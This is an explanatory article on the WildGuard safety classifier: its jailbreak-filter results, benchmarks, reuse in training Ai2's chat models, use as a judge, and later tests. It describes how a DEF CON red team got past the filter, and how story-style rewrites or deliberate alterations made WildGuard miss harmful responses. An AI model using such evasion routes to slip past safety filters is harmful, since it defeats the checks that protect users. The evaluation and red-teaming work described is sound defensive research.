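Han and colleagues tested WildGuard as a filter on the chatbot Tulu 2 7B. If WildGuard labeled either the prompt or the response as harmful, the system replaced the response with a refusal. The test used 2,000 harmful and 250 benign adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak evaluation set, and GPT-4 judged whether the user got an answer. The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, which had stronger safety training. The table again reports RTA for benign prompts only.

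| Filter | Tulu 2, ASR | Tulu 2, RTA | Llama 3, ASR | Llama 3, RTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% | 17.4% | 7.6% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% | 14.2% | 8.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% | 12.2% | 10.0% |

Tulu 2 answered about 1,596 harmful prompts without WildGuard and 48 with it. WildGuard also added one refusal among the 250 benign prompts for Tulu 2, and one for Llama 3. One case in 250 is too few to estimate the rate of added refusals precisely, and the true rate for prompts like these could be as high as about 2%.

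The other filters either let through too many attacks or blocked too many benign prompts. Llama Guard 2 rarely blocked a benign prompt, but two-thirds of the successful attacks still got through. Aegis-Guard comes in two versions. The defensive version counts content that its developers classed as "needs caution" as harmful, and the permissive version does not. The defensive version stopped most attacks but also caused Tulu 2 to refuse 40 of the 250 benign prompts. With the permissive version, Tulu 2 refused nine, but nearly three times as many attacks got through.

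Filtering worked about as well as training the chatbot on WildJailbreak. Without a filter, a version of Tulu 2 trained on that data had an ASR of 2.3% and refused 1.2% of the benign prompts. Adding WildGuard lowered its ASR to 0.7%. A filter is useful when an operator can't retrain the chatbot, but it requires running a second model with 7 billion parameters on every exchange.

### Does it work on other people's prompts?

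WildTeaming generated both the test prompts and part of WildGuard's training data, as in the WildJailbreak training experiments. This may have given WildGuard an advantage over Llama Guard 2 and Aegis-Guard. The adversarial part of WildGuardTest has the same problem.

The retraining experiment suggests that this advantage is limited. The version trained without synthetic adversarial data still scored 77.1 on adversarial prompts, compared with 74.5 for Aegis-Guard and 46.1 for Llama Guard 2. Most of WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 2 therefore doesn't depend on training on WildTeaming's output.

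Benchmarks from other groups offer a more independent test. Across five of them, WildGuard averages 86.1 on prompt harm and GPT-4 averages 84.6. Two of the five contain only harmful prompts, so a tool that flagged everything would score 100 on them. On the other three, WildGuard still leads, averaging 77.4 to GPT-4's 74.4 and Llama Guard 2's 65.0. Its training data helped, because it includes prompts from the Aegis benchmark's accompanying training set. Without the annotator-written data, WildGuard's score on that benchmark falls from 89.4 to 79.4. On OpenAI's benchmark, WildGuard scores 72.1, slightly above GPT-4's 70.5 but below Llama Guard 2's 76.1.

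For response harm, WildGuard averages 82.4 and GPT-4 averages 82.0. These averages include XSTest-Resp, which the team counts as public because its prompts are public. Without it, GPT-4 is slightly ahead.

Few of these benchmarks contain many jailbreaks. ToxicChat, for example, marks only 91 of its 2,853 prompts as adversarial. The most relevant outside test is HarmBench's set of 602 responses, 569 of which are to jailbreaks generated by various automatic methods. WildGuard scored 86.3 there, about the same as GPT-4's 86.1 and well above Llama Guard 2's 77.8. This is good evidence that WildGuard can judge responses to jailbreaks from other sources, but there is much less evidence that it can recognise such jailbreaks from the prompt alone. The 2.4% ASR in the filter experiment is therefore probably too low an estimate for other kinds of attack.

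### The limitations the team describes

Han and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic prompts may differ from what people write, and that their small sample of real chats can't cover every situation. The responses come from a limited set of models, so WildGuard may be less accurate on chatbots that answer in a different style. Ai2 lists English as WildGuard's only language.

The team also had to choose definitions of harm and refusal that other people may not share. A tool built around a different definition can score badly on WildGuardTest even if it works as its developers intended. This weakens the comparisons above, since WildGuard is the only tool in them that was trained on the test's definitions.

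WildGuard does not report which of the 13 kinds of risk it has detected. An operator who wants to send a user in a mental health crisis to a helpline, but block a request for malware, needs another tool to tell the two apart. The team also warns that WildGuard will sometimes make mistakes, which in an automated system can let harmful requests and responses through.

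## How the tools have been used and tested since 2024

Ai2 and other groups have trained chat models on the data released in 2024, used it to train or test other guard models, and run WildGuard itself as a judge of chatbots' responses or as a live filter.

### Training data for chat models

Ai2 is the best-documented user. Its Tülu 3 chat models, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1, learned from 50,000 prompts from each of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. That is about a tenth of the data in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example responses. The next stage, preference tuning, shows the model a better and a worse response to the same prompt. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family that Ai2 trained from scratch, give these counts:

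| Model and stage | WildJailbreak prompts | WildGuardMix prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 50,000 | 50,000 | 939,344 |
| Tülu 3, preference tuning | 26,356 | 26,356 | 425,145 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 41,100 | 38,315 | 2,268,468 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, supervised fine-tuning | 40,002 | 36,673 | 2,253,916 |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference tuning | 5,616 | 5,338 | 200,000 |

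The total for Tülu 3's preference tuning covers several model sizes, and no single model used all of it.

Olmo 2, which came between the two, almost certainly used the same safety data as Tülu 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes its training mix as an adaptation of Tülu 3's, with 939,104 prompts for the 7B and 13B models. That is 240 fewer than Tülu 3's mix, which included 240 "hardcoded" prompts with handwritten answers. If those were the ones removed, all 100,000 safety prompts remain. A second mix, for the 1B and 32B models, has 866,138 prompts after further filtering.

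The WildGuard team made WildGuardMix to train a classifier, but Ai2 used it mainly as a source of prompts for its chat models. The Tülu 3 team had GPT-4o write new responses because the original ones came from weaker models. The team also removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix because those prompts overlapped with its safety tests.

To find out what the safety data contributed, the team retrained the 8B model without it. The average score on six safety benchmarks fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The average on the other eleven benchmarks was 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it, so the data did not visibly reduce general ability.

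This experiment can't show how much of the gain came from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, because the team also removed about 11,000 prompts from CoCoNot, a dataset about requests that a model should decline. The measurement isn't independent either, because WildGuard judged the responses on all six benchmarks, and two of the six are the test sets of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. Two of WildGuard's authors, Nathan Lambert and Nouha Dziri, also worked on Tülu 3.

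Benchmarks from other groups are therefore more informative. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model scored 88.3 on Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks, compared with 45.0 for Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On HarmBench, it scored 98.4 to Meta's 82.8. On XSTest, which also penalises over-refusal, Meta's model scored slightly higher, at 92.7 to 90.4.

Some of this protection disappeared in later training. The 8B model's safety average dropped to 87.2 after preference tuning and to 85.5 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and its score on Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks fell from 88.3 to 62.0. The 70B model lost 26 points on the same test. One likely reason is that the team chose the better response in each pair using GPT-4o's ratings for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness.

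Olmo 3's Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. For their supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 reused Tülu 3's safety prompts but took the reasoning and responses from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. After this stage, the 32B version had a safety average of only 64.8. The 32B Instruct model, which answers directly and whose training also drew on both datasets, averaged 92.1. The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but good safety prompts are not enough by themselves, and DeepSeek R1's responses may have been poor training examples. A longer run of reinforcement learning later raised the Think model's average from 68.8 to 83.6, although the data for that stage had no safety category.

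The tools have been used differently outside Ai2. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes an experiment that used WildJailbreak's harmful prompts without its ready-made refusals. The small chat model Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team then trained it by reinforcement learning on 13,700 samples in its reasoning mode and 6,700 in its direct mode. The team tested the trained model on WildJailbreak's own evaluation set. It graded the results with WildGuard and a large Qwen model rather than its own guard model, because a chatbot can learn to score well with one particular grader without becoming safer.

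### WildGuard among newer guard models

Developers of guard models have reused the data more directly. GuardReasoner, a 2025 family of guard models that reason before giving a verdict, draws on WildGuard's training set among other sources. PolyGuard, also from 2025, extends moderation to 17 languages, including Korean and Japanese, while WildGuard officially covers only English. PolyGuard's developers, who include WildTeaming's first author Liwei Jiang, combined translations of WildGuardMix with real conversations in many languages. But a translated prompt keeps the original's assumptions about what is offensive or illegal, so a dataset written in Korean from the start, as KoSBi was, is more likely to include prejudices that are absent from English data.

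*RealGuard* (2026), which introduces another reasoning guard model, compares several of these tools on six benchmarks of harmful prompts. The table shows three of the paper's results beside the 2024 WildGuard scores reported by Han and colleagues. The WildGuard average is calculated from those scores, with each benchmark weighted by its size, as in *RealGuard*.

| Guard model | F1 on WildGuardTest prompts | Weighted F1 on six benchmarks |
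|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9 | about 78 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 87.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 89.7 | 76.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.6 | 68.8 |

The strict setting of Qwen3Guard counts borderline content as harmful. On these numbers, WildGuard is still competitive at recognising harmful prompts and well ahead of Llama Guard 3. It is no longer ahead in efficiency, since GuardReasoner-1B gets almost the same average with about a seventh of the parameters. The table is too short to rank WildGuard overall. GuardReasoner also comes in larger versions, and differences in how developers define harm could easily account for a gap of one or two points.

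*RealGuard* reports F1 scores of 92.8 and 88.5 for WildGuard's refusal detection on two benchmarks, practically the same as in 2024. The Llama Guard models in that comparison still produce no refusal labels, which leaves fewer tools for measuring over-refusal and probably explains much of WildGuard's continued use.

Researchers in the field have also come to depend on the 2024 work for testing. For adversarial prompts, *RealGuard* uses 796 examples from WildGuardTest, 89 from ToxicChat and 2,210 from WildJailbreak. About 97% of these examples come from one research group, and most come from one method of writing jailbreaks. Guard models trained on the 2024 data therefore have the same advantage here that WildGuard had in its own team's tests.

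### WildGuard as a judge

Researchers now often use WildGuard to count refusals in experiments unrelated to moderation tools. A typical example is *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which studies how to train models to refuse one kind of request without refusing similar but harmless ones. It runs WildGuard on responses to XSTest's 250 safe prompts and reports the share classified as refusals. It does the same for 1,539 prompts that a model should refuse and 1,539 that it should answer.

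The way the study's software reads WildGuard's verdicts can affect the result. WildGuard writes its verdict as text, and the software looks for the words that mark a refusal. If they are missing, it counts the response as compliance, even when WildGuard has produced no usable verdict. The researchers did record these failures when they built the training data, and found one in the discarded set, so the effect here is probably tiny. It might be larger with a chatbot whose responses are unusually long or garbled.

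Two other works checked WildGuard against a second judge. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests whether models stop refusing harmful requests when an operator compresses their working memory to save space. It uses WildGuard to count refusals and Llama Guard 3 to relabel a sample of 200 responses. The two tools agreed on 186 responses, with a kappa of 0.84. The 14 disagreements split evenly, so WildGuard was no more lenient or strict than Llama Guard 3 in this sample.

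Llama Guard 3 has no refusal label, so the team counted a "safe" label as a refusal, as the WildGuard team had done with the earlier versions. The shortcut is reasonable here because all the prompts came from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. But the comparison included no human labels, so it could miss mistakes that both classifiers made.

*MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing models with text, images and other media, found much less agreement in longer conversations between its main judge and WildGuard, which it used as a check. The judge sorts responses into grades such as refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The table shows how often the two agreed, depending on whether partial compliance counted as a successful attack.

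| Conversations | What counts as success | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn (1,175) | Full compliance | 98.3% | 0.65 |
| Single-turn (1,175) | Full or partial compliance | 97.3% | 0.56 |
| Multi-turn (290) | Full compliance | 62.1% | 0.28 |
| Multi-turn (290) | Full or partial compliance | 78% | 0.53 |

The single-turn agreement is almost perfect, but the kappa of 0.65 implies that two judges labelling at random, at the same overall rates, would have agreed about 95% of the time, so nearly all of the responses must have fallen into one category. In the multi-turn conversations, where the attacker works toward the goal over several messages, many responses probably gave away part of what the attacker wanted. WildGuard tended to label these harmful, so it matched the main judge better once partial compliance counted. Its agreement with human labels on 140 of these items was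 only moderate, with a kappa of 0.44.

Experimenters can reasonably use WildGuard to judge single responses to plainly harmful requests. For long conversations, the result depends heavily on how the experiment treats partial answers, so it would be worth having people label a sample.

### WildGuard as a live filter

In August 2024, two months after WildGuard's release, 495 participants at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas looked for flaws in OLMo, Ai2's language model at the time, and tried to get past WildGuard, which served as its filter. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the event from the judges' perspective. Participants submitted 200 reports over two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The vast majority of reports concerned the filter.

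During DEF CON, the organisers discovered that the filter was weaker than they had intended. In the WildGuard team's own experiments, a harmful label triggered a fixed refusal, but at DEF CON the system instead prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction, which made jailbreaks easier. WildGuard's accuracy alone would not have revealed this weakness, because a user could still get an answer to a prompt that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful.

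The event doesn't show how often WildGuard fails, because participants were searching for failures and reported the ones they found, but it did produce evidence that some failures were systematic. At first the organisers did not accept a single failed prompt as enough evidence of a flaw. During the first day they began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a general pattern. They then received so many individual jailbreaks that at the end of the day they stopped paying for any that weren't part of a pattern. One security engineer, who focused on systematic ways around WildGuard, still won several of the $500 payments and $2,350 in total.

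The judges also had trouble deciding which outputs were harmful. Some information was dangerous only if the user had bad intentions, and some depictions of religious figures are illegal in one country and ordinary in another. McGregor and colleagues, who include Jiang, Rao and Dziri from the WildGuard team, encountered the same disagreement about harm as WildGuardTest's annotators had.

### How easily style misleads a judge

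*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four open safety judges give the same verdict when a response says the same thing in different words. The test used 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses that people had already labelled. WildGuard was the most accurate, at 93%. It missed one harmful response and wrongly flagged six harmless ones.

The team then had a language model rewrite every response in three styles, while human labels stayed almost exactly the same. Bullet points and formal news prose made little difference to WildGuard. Stories did more damage:

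| Judge | False negative rate, original | False negative rate, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.70 |

For WildGuard, the rise amounts to five more missed responses out of 50, so the exact rate is uncertain. It also flagged fewer harmless stories, which left its overall accuracy at 91%. But the missed responses matter for the experiments above, because many jailbreaks present a harmful request as fiction, and a chatbot that complies will often answer with a story. If WildGuard misses more of those answers, an experiment that relies on it will undercount how often such jailbreaks succeed.

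Eiras and colleagues also showed that deliberate alterations to a response could raise WildGuard's false negative rate to 1.00, meaning it classified every harmful response as safe. This is a serious problem for a filter that faces attackers, or when a chatbot is trained against WildGuard's verdicts and could find the same weakness by accident. It matters less in an ordinary experiment, where nobody is trying to fool the judge.

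WildGuard's baseline miss rate was only 2% on the 50 harmful responses in this study, but about a third on those in its own test set when Feng and colleagues ran it there. The 50 responses were probably clearer cases, so the lower figure is a poor guide to how often WildGuard misses borderline content.

Some, but not all, newer judges have similar weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance* (September 2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested eight judges, not including WildGuard, on 600 responses. They added fixed text around each response, leaving the response itself unchanged, and counted how often a correct verdict became wrong. One addition reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Another reversed 12.3% for Llama Guard 4, Meta's newer guard model. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, no addition reversed more than 1.2%, which is less than the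 rate at which its verdicts changed on identical input.

Instructions also made a large difference. A stricter grading prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing cut the 19.9% to 1.7%. WildGuard's users can less easily fix errors by changing the prompt, because the model learned one fixed task format.

The choice of judge even changed which chatbot appeared safest. All eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of the original responses, though one of the eight was a simple keyword search. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their set of responses could not support a stable ranking. This is a reason for caution about Tülu 3's safety average, since a single judge scored all six benchmarks.

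### Han's research since 2025

Han has continued to work on safety, but no longer mainly on moderation. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), led by Ashkan Yousefpour and co-authored by Han, presents RepBend, a fine-tuning method intended to make a chatbot safer by changing its internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes as it processes text. Training pushes the model's representations of harmful text away from those of a copy of the original model, while keeping its representations of safe text close to the copy's so that the model stays useful.

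RepBend is based on the idea that a jailbreak can reword a request in endless ways, but the model still has to represent the harmful content to produce it. The paper reports that, across a range of jailbreak tests, the method cut attack success rates by 95% in the best case, with little loss of general ability. Unlike WildGuard, RepBend requires access to the chatbot's weights, but it needs no second model at run time.

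DUSK, another 2025 project Han co-authored, tests unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget particular training documents. Earlier tests mostly assumed that the documents to forget and the documents to keep had nothing in common. In DUSK they share some facts, so a good method must erase what appears only in the unwanted documents and preserve what the others also contain. The methods tested could usually remove the text itself but had trouble separating the unique facts from the shared ones. Moderation and over-refusal involve a similar difficulty, since a crude intervention removes harmless material along with the harmful.

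Han's other work from that year is about data for reasoning models. Retro-Search revisits a model's written reasoning to look for better or shorter paths, and uses the improved versions for training. Prismatic Synthesis generates new problems to make a training set more diverse. Neither is a safety project, but Prismatic Synthesis, like WildTeaming, aims to generate more varied examples.
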